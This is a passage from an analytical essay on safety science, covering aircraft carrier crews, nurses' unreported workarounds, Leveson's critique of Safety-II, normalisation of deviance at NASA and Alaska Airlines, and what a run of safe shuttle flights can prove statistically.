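Perrow argues that complex, tightly coupled systems need central and local control at once. Theorists of high-reliability organisations, which run such systems with extraordinarily few accidents, reply that these organisations can switch between the two (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019, *HRO and RE*). They attribute the safety record partly to overlapping skills and to an ability to move decisions away from the formal chain of command when conditions become demanding.

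The carriers' landing procedure is an example of this overlap. An aircraft lands by catching a cable, and sailors must set four separate engines to suit its speed and weight. As many as a dozen people around the ship may listen as they do this, and experienced listeners react almost immediately to any departure from the routine. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the *Enterprise* this way 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft.

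Rochlin and colleagues add in a note that the navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time. The ship's record therefore omits the number of errors the listeners caught, which would be the best measure of their contribution.

One episode comes closer to a test. To save money, the navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They succeeded, although the referees adjusted the evaluation to allow for the change, and the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment. The ship's design had not changed, so the reduced practice seemed to have made it less safe. This is a single case without a comparison ship, but it supports Woods's point that people's ability to adapt depends on resources that budget cuts can remove. The researchers also describe the navy as reluctant to admit that a ship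 is not ready until the problem is serious, so senior officers may learn late that a crew is near the limit of what it can handle.

The evidence has other limits. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the groups in the original research were parts of larger organisations and did not necessarily represent the whole. Flight operations are only part of what a carrier does. The safety record also reflects better equipment. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 navy aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and 7 in 2015, without adjusting for how many aircraft the navy flew or for how long. In the years after 1946 the navy introduced angled decks, a lens system to guide landings and radar control of approaches. Rochlin and colleagues point out that crews had to learn at sea how to use each of these, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the engineers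 and how much from the sailors.

### Nurses who fix the problem and move on

The carriers were unusual in that everyone on deck had the authority to raise an alarm and could expect someone to act on it. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003) had much less authority to raise an alarm and much less reason to expect a response. Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine US hospitals for a total of 239 hours, then interviewed 12 nurses at seven of those hospitals.

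The study recorded 194 failures, or about one every 75 minutes. Of these, 166 were problems that stopped a nurse from doing a task, such as missing drugs, broken equipment or absent information. The other 28 were errors, in which someone did a task wrongly or unnecessarily when existing information could have prevented the mistake. Errors were probably more common than this count, because the researchers watched the work from the nurses' point of view and people do not notice their own errors while making them.

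For 93% of the problems, the nurse did just what she needed to continue caring for her patient. Only 7% of responses drew anyone's attention to the failure, even counting brief mentions to the person responsible. If that percentage refers to the 166 problems, it is about 12. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, citing Tucker's research, reports only one instance in which the hospital changed its system to stop a problem from recurring.

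One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including extra for her colleagues. This helped her ward but may have left the other one short. The Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002) gives another example from the research, in which nurses repeatedly searched the nursery for security tags that had fallen off newborns' ankles. Each search may have solved that day's problem, but the tags were just as likely to fall off the next day.

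The nurses were diligent. Of those the researchers watched for a whole shift, nine out of ten stayed late without pay, for 45 minutes on average. Tucker and Edmondson blame three practices that hospitals usually value. Hospitals praise people who solve problems alone, staff their units too tightly to leave time for investigation, and give nurses independence by removing managers who could deal with other departments. Most of the nurses they interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope alone. When nurses did ask for help, they often went to someone they knew well rather than the person best placed to fix the cause.

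A hypothetical example shows why even a conscientious nurse might not report a fault. Suppose a wrong default in the software wastes five minutes a week for each of 20 nurses, and reporting it properly takes half an hour. Once the fault is fixed, the ward recovers that half hour in about two days, but the nurse who reported it needs six weeks to recover her own time. She gets nothing back if nobody fixes it. One nurse told the researchers that her colleagues used to suggest changes, but nobody seemed to listen and they had stopped trying.

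A nurse's local fix protects today's patient but hides the fault from anyone who could remove it. Tucker and Edmondson call the result an illusory equilibrium. The ward seems to be coping, but its nurses lose an average of 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have prevented. Over time some burn out or leave, and those who remain have even less energy to pursue the causes.

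The researchers mostly sought out hospitals with reputations for excellent nursing, so the low reporting rate is unlikely to be the result of choosing badly run ones. But the sample was uneven, with more than a third of the observation at one 47-bed hospital and only an hour and a half at another. The study also did not measure how many injuries the nurses' fixes prevented, and many of the problems, such as missing linen, were mainly a nuisance. The study is good evidence that staff constantly compensate for problems and rarely report them, but much weaker evidence that their compensating explains a hospital's safety record.

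### Leveson's criticism

Leveson co-edited the first book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, but she has since sharply criticized Safety-II. She objects first to its vocabulary. Almost anything can "go right" in a hospital, including patients enjoying their meals or managers cutting costs by employing fewer people. A chemical plant can meet its production quota every day while releasing more toxic waste. Leveson points out that increasing the number of things that go right does not necessarily reduce the number that go wrong, and may increase it. She therefore prefers to name particular losses and the hazards that lead to them.

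She also denies that Safety-I describes what safety engineers do. Hospitals sterilise instruments before anyone gets an infection, and almost every industry tries to prevent accidents as well as investigate them. Engineers also don't generally regard people as a liability. US regulators resist airliners with only one pilot mainly because of safety.

Leveson's objection to learning from success is more fundamental. A long run of good results can hide a danger, as it did with the Therac-25. When a car's brakes fail, an investigator already knows why brakes normally work and needs to find out why these did not. Leveson also finds Hollnagel's statement that things happen in much the same way whatever the outcome too vague to understand, and complains that his books contain almost no examples.

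Part of this has a reasonable answer. Hollnagel, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite had already written in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015) that the two approaches complement each other, so Safety-II does not require anyone to stop investigating accidents. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* is also the kind of example Leveson asks for. The officer's early departure for the wheelhouse was common practice, as Leveson notes in her own account of the disaster, and an investigator can discover that only by asking about ordinary crossings.

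The nurse study is another example. Tucker and Edmondson studied shifts on which little seemed, from outside the ward, to have gone wrong. They found that those shifts were full of failures and recommended that managers remove the causes. Their evidence therefore supports both Hollnagel's advice to watch everyday work and Leveson's advice about what to do next. It does not support Hollnagel's definition of safety, since a count of patients who received clean sheets would have made these wards look excellent.

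Hollnagel and Leveson also disagree about whether restricting what people can do prevents accidents. Hollnagel argues that an organisation cannot prevent bad outcomes by constraining how people vary their work, because good outcomes depend on the same variation. Leveson's counterexample is the locked cockpit door, which keeps hijackers out. On a Germanwings flight, it also kept the captain out while his co-pilot flew the aircraft into a mountain. She still considers the lock right, because attempts to break in are a much more likely danger. The example supports Hollnagel's claim that constraints have drawbacks, but not his conclusion that they can't prevent accidents.

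Leveson also objects that Safety-II gives front-line staff a duty they can't perform. She argues that nurses and technicians cannot be responsible for anticipating every adverse event, and that in most industries specialists do this work with help from front-line staff. The nurse study partly supports her, since the nurses barely had time to finish their own tasks. But specialists also depend on what nurses know, as the specialist who maintained the ordering software in Sydney did.

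She is less persuasive about high-reliability organisations. She says that organisations that followed high-reliability principles "religiously" were involved in some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Two disasters can show that the principles don't guarantee safety, but to show that they don't help, she would need to compare accident rates among organisations that did and did not follow them.

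### Who carries the burden

Researchers sympathetic to resilience have also raised concerns about the load on individuals. Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson (2015), in *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety*, reviewed 61 peer-reviewed papers to find out who was supposed to be resilient in each. It was front-line staff in 19 papers and teams or managers in 16. Only 11 papers covered connections between levels of the organisation, and in 17 the answer was unclear. The categories overlap slightly.

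About two-thirds of the review's empirical papers, which studied real workplaces, attributed resilience to front-line staff, teams or managers. Only about a quarter of the theoretical papers did so, and they were more likely to describe resilience as a property of the whole system. Bergström and colleagues worry that the idea of resilience mainly serves to shift the remaining risks of a complex system onto individuals, who must then rely on their own ability to adapt.

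The review left out books and conference papers, where much of the field publishes, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Describing a nurse's corrections doesn't make her responsible for every error she misses, but a manager who credits staff when a ward stays safe may find it natural to blame them after an accident. Bergström and colleagues note that Hollnagel and a co-author explained the Fukushima disaster partly by overconfidence and complacency, although resilience engineers had set out to avoid explaining accidents by people's shortcomings.

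The review also describes research on sea fishing by Morel, Amalberti and Chauvin, who separate resilience from safety altogether. In borderline weather the safest decision is to stop fishing, but a resilient skipper keeps fishing and relies on his skill. The same could be true of an understaffed ward, where experienced nurses may keep beds open when closing them would be safer.

### Dangerous and inevitable

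The software engineer Lorin Hochstein tried to reconcile the two sides in a 2020 post on his blog, Surfing Complexity. As he understands Leveson, a system that needs human adaptation to stay safe is dangerous, because its designers have left a hazard uncontrolled. Resilience engineers reply that no design is ever complete, so people will always have to adapt. Hochstein thinks both are right, and that relying on adaptation is "both dangerous and inevitable". In his view, organisations should therefore design out the hazards they can and build staff expertise to handle the rest. He rejects only the extreme claims that engineers can design a perfectly safe system or that trying to reduce the need for adaptation is pointless.

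Neither side defends the extreme version of its view. Leveson accepts that designers will miss things, and Cook credits designed safeguards with stopping most failures. They still disagree about how much designers will miss. The post's page includes a quotation from an unpublished paper in which Leveson writes that it is "usually possible to predict the emergent behavior" of engineered systems, and a remark that this may be the fundamental disagreement. A hospital that can afford either a software engineer or another nurse, but not both, has to estimate how much designers will miss.

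The answer probably depends on the hazard. Anyone can foresee that a feeding tube might be connected to an oxygen supply, so there is little excuse for relying on nurses to catch that mistake. The hidden interactions in the STELLA cases were much harder to foresee, and an engineer who knew the software well was some protection against all of them. Once a nurse has noticed a wrong default dose and told someone who can change it, that error is foreseeable too, and there is little excuse for leaving other nurses to catch it.

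Hochstein expects good design and human expertise to inform each other, but this is the most vulnerable part of his hope. In the hospitals Tucker and Edmondson studied, staff discovered faults throughout the day, and the information seldom reached anyone who could act on it. When that happens, the staff's skill makes redesign less likely, because the people who could pay for it see a ward that works.

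Better design can weaken expertise. Cook argues that people learn to recognise the limits of safe operation only by encountering failure. If engineers eliminated nearly all wrong orders, nurses would get less practice at spotting the rest and have less reason to look for them. Engineers should still fix faults in the software, but the hospital would then have to deliberately maintain nurses' skill, as the navy does through continuous training, and pay for nursing time that would look unnecessary on most shifts.

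## People who come to accept failures as normal

People who have normalised a failure no longer see anything to put right, unlike the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study, who knew something had gone wrong because they had to fix it before they could carry on. The best-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging the seals that failed.

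### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the two solid rocket boosters that helped lift the space shuttle. Each booster was made of steel cases stacked end to end, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Every joint had a primary ring and a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol originally expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any damage was a departure from the design.

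Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, looks back on her ten-year study of how that standard changed. Working from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she found a sequence of decisions that repeated from launch to launch:

1. Engineers inspected the boosters after a flight and found damage, a sign of possible danger.
2. NASA formally acknowledged the problem.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
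4. Managers and engineers formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

If a flight came back safely, the damage already accepted became the baseline for judging the next one. Readers can trace how the baseline moved in the commission's records.

| Flight | Damage found afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring, the first erosion in flight | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
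| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of a primary ring in each booster | NASA accepted "some" erosion on the next flight |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot beyond several primary rings, and the first sign of heat on a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |
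| 61-A, October 1985 | More erosion, and soot beyond two primary rings | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight |

The decision after 41-B mattered most because it set a numerical limit on acceptable damage. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held at three times the pressure of a firing motor. NASA concluded that erosion need not delay a launch. From then on, reviewers could check whether new damage fell within that limit, and they had less reason to ask why the rings were being damaged.

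Some of the damage came from a safety check in which technicians pumped air between the two rings before each flight to make sure they sealed. The air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and at ignition hot gas shot through the holes. When NASA raised the test pressure to make the check more reliable, damage became more common. In the joints near the nozzle, the share of flights with a problem rose from 12% to 56% after one increase and to 88% after the next. Engineers at both organisations knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure, because a weaker test could pass a ring that was not sealing.

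Warnings also lost detail as they moved up through NASA's four levels of review. Flight 51-C had launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest up to then, and Thiokol named low temperature as a factor in the damage. An 18-page briefing at a middle level included that warning. The briefing at the top-level review was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

On the evening before Challenger's last flight, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol engineers argued in a teleconference against launching. Thiokol's management first supported them, then reversed its position. The joint that failed was at about 31°F.

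### Were the managers gambling?

The obvious explanation is that NASA's managers knew the danger and took a chance to keep to the schedule. Sociologists call such people amoral calculators, meaning that they break a safety rule when they judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, summarises the official case that the managers knew or should have known the joints were hazardous, and neither told senior officials nor acted promptly. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette.

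Vaughan began with the same theory. She was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and the commission had described several broken rules. In the thirteenth month of her research she checked three of the most controversial actions against NASA's procedures and found that all three complied. A waiver, for instance, was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review, though to the commissioners it had sounded like a decision to ignore a launch constraint. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared on the charts for every part of the shuttle, because a standard procedure required engineers to state which remaining risks they accepted.

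She also found that the engineers who opposed the final launch had written many of the earlier assessments that the seals were safe to fly. The commission's hearings had obscured this. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

Vaughan gives three reasons why so many competent people went along. First, each safe return strengthened a shared belief that they understood the problem. Second, budget cuts and a crowded schedule made compromises between cost and safety an ordinary part of the job. One booster manager told her he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the joints, because a booster with a failed parachute sank and was expensive to lose. Third, the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, even from people whose job was to look for it, which she calls structural secrecy.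 Safety officials depended on the project's own engineers to tell them what was dangerous, and those engineers had already decided that the seals were not dangerous.

Her evidence against a deliberate gamble is strong, but she sometimes claims too much. She says that nobody at NASA violated the rules. Yet NASA's problem-reporting rules required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, and the commission found that they had not. Challenger flew without a recorded waiver because staff had wrongly marked the problem as closed. She also writes that everybody knew about the recurring damage, but the commission concluded that those who decided to launch were unaware of the joint's recent history.

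Vaughan's account is least convincing on the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly. In July 1985 he warned his company's vice-president of a possible "catastrophe". Vaughan argues that the word had lost its force at NASA, where it was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" and specified that he meant the loss of human life. That October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!", and Ebeling later told other engineers that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until someone fixed the seals. Neither engineer had come to see the damage as normal. When Boisjoly read Vaughan's manuscript, he complained that she made the engineers sound like puppets.

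Normalisation took hold among the people with the authority to stop the flights, and the engineers who resisted it could not get their warnings through the review process. NASA could solve the problem by replacing the managers if they had knowingly taken excessive risks, but if they were conscientious people in a system that made the risk look ordinary, their replacements would probably make the same decisions.

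### Columbia

After the Challenger disaster, NASA replaced the managers responsible, who either moved to other posts or retired early. It also began recording all anomalies to track trends, included engineers at every level of the flight review, and put astronauts into management. But on 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, after a piece of insulating foam had struck it during launch.

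Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how closely the Columbia accident resembled the Challenger accident. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and they had still returned safely. The signs of danger were mixed, since a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, and weak, since the worst cases seemed to have unusual causes. Eventually they became routine, and another strike seemed to show that the shuttle was behaving as expected. A few days after the Columbia accident, the programme manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the likely cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

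The reforms had left the pressures in place. The commission had called for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The office NASA set up lacked this authority, and safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the projects they were supposed to check. The White House and Congress continued to set budgets that pushed managers to economise.

The Columbia accident is the best support for Vaughan's view, because different people in the same system repeated the pattern 17 years after Challenger. The support is not fully independent, though, because she worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia, and the board compared its findings with her account of Challenger. She had also predicted another accident in her 1996 book, but that is weaker evidence for her view than it might seem, since anyone who thought the shuttle dangerous for any reason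 would have predicted the same.

### What pushes practice towards the limit

A committee at NASA formally changed the standard, but in many workplaces the standard shifts without anyone deciding to change it. Three researchers have tried to explain why.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation as working inside a space with three edges. Past the first it loses money, past the second the staff have more work than they can do, and past the third there is an accident. Managers push steadily away from financial loss and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the accident edge. Nothing pushes back as steadily, because people can see costs and workload every day but often learn where the safety limit is only by crossing it. Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung called the result a "systematic migration of organizational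 behavior toward accidents".

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, used the term "practical drift" for what happens when several groups separately depart from shared written procedures. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he studied how two American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Each unit had adapted the procedures to suit its own work, and for a long time the differences did no harm because the units rarely depended on one another closely. When they suddenly did, each expected the others to be following the rules as written.

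Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* illustrates the term "drift into failure" with Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A large screw in the tail moved the stabiliser, which controls whether the nose points up or down. Without enough grease, the nut on the screw wore away until its thread failed. When the aircraft type first flew in the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours.

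| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Multiple of the original 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300 to 350 | 1 |
| 1985 | 700 | 2.3 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 4 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 5.3 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 8.5 |

From 1985 on, no single step lengthened the interval by more than about 60%. Committees of airlines, regulators and manufacturers worked on the standards, and Dekker says each extension made sense to the people who approved it. Most of the extensions were side effects of rescheduling general maintenance. In 1996, for example, the airline began scheduling greasing every eight months, with no limit on flight hours.

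The airline also came to use a second safeguard less often. Mechanics could measure how far the nut had worn by testing how loosely it sat on the screw. The manufacturer recommended this test every 3,600 hours, but by 1996 the airline was doing it about every 9,550. The aircraft that crashed was last tested in 1997, when the looseness was exactly at the permitted limit. After six days, and after a second measurement found less looseness, the airline returned it to service without replacing the parts.

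The longer interval also made an ordinary lapse more dangerous. Investigators found no evidence that mechanics had properly greased the screw at the last scheduled time. One missed greasing would have left the screw without fresh grease for 600 or 700 hours on the original schedule, but on the new one the gap was about 5,100 hours.

Dekker traces drift to the fact that savings are easier to measure than lost safety. An airline knows at once how much time it saves by servicing an aircraft less often, but it can't easily tell how much safety it has given up. He adds that drift makes incident reporting ineffective. In 1985 a mechanic might have reported a wear test that was thousands of hours late. By 1996 the official schedule allowed the same interval, so a mechanic would have had no reason to report it.

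*Organisational Amnesia* (Berman and Wright, 2015) suggests that people forget the reason for a limit while the limit is still in force. A plant may begin with a cautious cap on its stock of a dangerous material. Small excesses do no harm, the people who set the cap leave, and someone eventually asks to raise it because, from experience, it seems too strict. Berman and Wright compare this to a room whose owner doesn't notice how shabby it has become until she redecorates. They also describe an opposite mistake, in which people treat each problem as a one-off and never consider the problems together.

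### Evidence from experiments and other industries

Accident histories can show that people grew more confident after lucky escapes, but not that the escapes caused the confidence. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested for a causal link in experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one, students, NASA staff and contractors read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager's decisions were always the same, but each participant read one of three endings. The mission went well, survived a fault only by chance, or failed because of the same fault. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no trouble, and well above the one whose mission failed.

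In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover when a severe storm was likely. All of them knew the odds that a storm would damage it. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive. Past survival would have been a fair reason for confidence if the odds had been unknown, but it should have made much less difference to people who knew them.

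These results fit Vaughan's account of how a safe return changes people's judgement. But they concern individuals who made a single decision in a game or a story, whereas NASA had years of engineering reviews that were supposed to correct such errors.

A systematic review of 33 studies found consistent evidence of normalisation in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the review and extends the idea to AI companies. The review's findings make it unlikely that NASA was peculiar, but they are weak evidence of how common normalisation is, because researchers who study it tend to look where they expect to find it.

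### When the harm itself becomes normal

At NASA and Alaska Airlines, people accepted a departure from a standard because it had not yet hurt anyone. People can also accept failures that regularly kill, such as road crashes. The World Health Organization's 2023 report on road safety estimated that crashes killed about 1.19 million people in 2021, or roughly 3,260 a day. If airliners killed that many passengers in one day, governments would ground them. Individual road crashes are investigated and families grieve, but the deaths rarely interrupt anything else, because a country can predict roughly how many it will have next year.

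People can go on accepting a harm as normal for much longer than a departure from a rule. NASA had to recognise the eroded seals as a failure once Challenger was destroyed. Road deaths mostly come one or two at a time, in different places and with different apparent causes, so no single crash forces a country to reconsider the total. Slightly wrong doses on the invented ward could likewise leave patients drowsy for years without forcing anyone to reconsider.

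Sweden's parliament rejected the idea that some road deaths are normal in 1997, when it adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody dies or is seriously injured in traffic. The policy assumes that people will keep making mistakes, and it makes road designers responsible for making those mistakes survivable. On many rural roads, for example, engineers put a cable barrier between opposing lanes, so a driver who drifts across the centre hits the cable rather than an oncoming car. Swedish road deaths fell from more than 500 a year to fewer than 250 by the early 2020s. Deaths also fell in other rich countries, so Sweden's decline does not prove that the goal itself made the difference.

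Tolerating some road deaths can arguably be reasonable, provided that someone compares the deaths with the cost of preventing them and looks again when cheaper protection becomes available. Almost everyone accepts some danger in return for being able to travel, and money spent on preventing one more road death might save more lives in a hospital. The deaths become normalised when nobody makes the comparison any more. Sweden still has road deaths and still lets people drive, but under the policy those deaths now count as failures of the road system, which somebody has to explain.

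### Is drift only visible afterwards?

The most serious weakness of this research is that it mostly studies cases that ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues say that their cases show how normalisation works but cannot show how often it ends in failure. Airlines often lengthen maintenance intervals, and most of those aircraft don't crash. Nobody would have written a history of a greasing schedule that went from 300 hours to 2,550 without an accident, though it would look just like the table above.

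Vaughan's finding about "acceptable risk" raises the same problem within NASA. The shuttle had about 60,000 components, and engineers accepted anomalies in many of them by the same procedure. Almost all of those decisions turned out well enough, so a manager could not conclude that a problem would destroy the vehicle just because engineers had repeatedly accepted it.

In hindsight, every earlier memo about the part that failed looks like an ignored warning, and people overlook the hundreds of memos about other parts. Dekker asks why, if the faults were as obvious as the accident report makes them seem, nobody saw them at the time.

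In at least one respect, though, the danger was visible beforehand. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers compared temperatures only for the flights with damage to the joints between rocket cases, and saw no pattern. The commission added the flights without damage and found that joints had been damaged on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. If damage had occurred on seven of the 24 flights at random, the chance that these would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. Someone could have done this calculation that evening, and Thiokol had identified cold as a likely factor a year earlier.

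Kenneth Pettersen and Paul Schulman raise a more basic objection in *Drift, adaptation, resilience and reliability*, which is that researchers have not separated drift clearly enough from useful adaptation. Both begin when people depart from a procedure because it doesn't suit the work. The aircraft carrier crews in the previous section did this well, and so did the nurse who rearranged her drug round. If a departure counts as drift only because it ended in an accident, calling it drift adds no information beyond the fact that there was an accident.

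### A test for changing a standard

People can reasonably judge a changed standard before they know the outcome by asking why it changed. Either they had independent evidence that the new standard was safe, or they relaxed the old one only because nothing bad had happened. Evidence is independent here if it could have counted against the change even though no one had yet been hurt.

Suppose a hospital ward manager wants to stop having a second nurse check high-risk drugs, because the nurses have already skipped the check on 300 nights without a serious injury. That is weak evidence that the check is unnecessary, since the ward may have been lucky. It would be better to keep the check for a month and count the errors the second nurse catches that the first missed. If there are several, the ward has a reason to keep the check, even though no patient has been harmed. If there are none in thousands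 of doses, it has a reason to consider dropping the check.

The test also answers part of Pettersen and Schulman's objection. A nurse who deviates from a procedure to handle an emergency is adapting, and she doesn't need a study first. The test applies when the ward starts treating the deviation as normal practice.

Alaska Airlines clearly fails this test. Its mechanics were measuring the wear on the screw, the evidence needed to judge whether less frequent greasing was safe. But nobody required them to keep the measurements, and Dekker reports that the manufacturer had expressed no interest in seeing them. A longer interval might have been justified if the wear had stayed constant after each extension, but the airline had no record to show whether it had.

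NASA's decision after flight 41-B is a harder case because its managers did have evidence: a calculated limit of 0.090 inches and a laboratory test at 0.095, either of which could have come out the other way. On this basis the decision narrowly passes. The test exceeded the prediction by less than 6%, and the calculation covered only a ring that had already sealed. A later test with 0.125 inches missing would have given a wider margin. NASA engineers also disputed Thiokol's figures for how far the joint opened under pressure, which affected whether the backup ring would work. The two organisations eventually agreed to settle the dispute with a "referee" test, but had not finished it when Challenger flew.

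In June 1985, engineers took apart the nozzle joint from flight 51-B and found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later asked the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, why anyone should trust the analysis for the other joints if it was wrong for that one. Mulloy said that the ring had never sealed and that a low-pressure leak test had failed to reveal it. NASA had since raised the test pressure for that joint, and it already used the higher pressure on the joints between the cases, where erosion had never exceeded the 0.053 inches found in 1981.

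So even here NASA was relying on more than luck. But Mulloy's answer explained why one ring had failed to seal, without showing that other rings would seal in all the conditions in which the shuttle might fly. That spring, Thiokol's engineers had compressed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly as a joint opens at ignition, when a backup ring has a fraction of a second to seal. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

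By the summer of 1985, NASA's standard rested on a calculation that assumed the primary ring would seal. But a primary ring had failed to seal on one flight, and a laboratory result had made the backup doubtful in cool weather. Continuing to fly unchanged fails the test, because the independent evidence was now against it and the case for flying relied mostly on the long run of safe returns. The last launch, at 31°F, had even less support, because no shuttle had flown with its joints colder than 53°F.

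## How to tell the explanations apart

NASA launched the space shuttle 24 times before Challenger's last flight and brought every crew home. Its managers took those flights as evidence that the shuttle was safe. It helps to know how much a record like this proves before asking whether design, staff or luck produced it.

### What 24 safe flights proved

Suppose each flight has the same chance p of ending in the loss of the shuttle, independently of the others. The chance that 24 flights in a row return safely is then (1 − p)<sup>24</sup>, which is 79% if p is 1% but only 5% if p is about 12%. Statisticians call 12% the 95% upper bound on p, because if p were any higher, 24 safe flights in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound is a pessimistic limit rather than an estimate, but it means the flights alone could not rule out a shuttle that would be lost once in every eight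 or nine launches.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report on the Challenger accident, Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

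| Chance of loss on each flight | Source of the figure | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Managers | 99.98% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | Engineers | 79% | 39% |
| 12% | Upper bound after 24 safe flights | 5% | more than 99.99% |

Safe flights were likely under either estimate, so they were weak evidence for choosing between them. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in the managers' estimate. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to bring the upper bound on the risk per flight down to 1 in 100, and about 300,000, or more than 800 years of daily launches, to bring it down to 1 in 100,000.

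NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost Challenger and Columbia. Two losses in 135 flights is about 1 in 68, which fits the engineers' estimate well and makes the managers' estimate almost impossible to defend. Even this longer record is compatible with a risk anywhere from about 0.2% to 5% per flight. It also combines flights from before and after NASA redesigned the boosters, and the two groups may not have been equally dangerous.

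Better evidence was available before the first shuttle was lost. The official responsible for range safety had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Some of those failures came from design errors that engineers later fixed, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. Special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but each shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

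Feynman used a similar method for the shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission ran each engine for about 500 seconds, so that is at least one surprise per 500 missions for each engine. The guess is rough, but it is based on far more running time than 24 flights could provide.

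Such evidence is useful only if people count the failures. Engineers had found cracks in the blades of the engines' fuel pumps. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft, treats a cracked blade as a failure. Some people at NASA argued for counting only blades that had broken completely, since mechanics could find and replace a cracked one between flights. Feynman accepted that they might be right, because three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and none had broken. But under their definition no engine had ever failed, even though the engines themselves had not changed.

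### One record, three different wards

The invented ward's managers face the same difficulty, because the log depends on what staff correct and what they count. A formula can separate these influences. It is an illustration devised for this purpose, and does not come from published research:

recorded failures = f × (1 − c) × (1 − n)

Here f is the share of orders that the software gets wrong, c is the share of wrong orders that staff correct in time, and n is the share of the remaining errors that staff no longer count.

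Suppose f is 2%, c is 95% and n is 50%. Out of 10,000 orders, the software gets 200 wrong. Nurses correct 190 of them, the other 10 reach patients, and staff log 5. On a second ward, f is 0.05% and nobody corrects anything, but staff record every error, so they also log 5 in 10,000. On a third ward, the software gets 200 orders wrong and nobody corrects them, but staff have stopped counting 97.5% of the errors, so they log 5 as well.

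| Per 10,000 orders | Ward with alert nurses | Ward with good software | Ward with lax counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 200 | 5 | 200 |
| Wrong doses that patients receive | 10 | 5 | 200 |
| Errors in the log | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Errors in the log if staff stop correcting | 100 | 5 | 5 |
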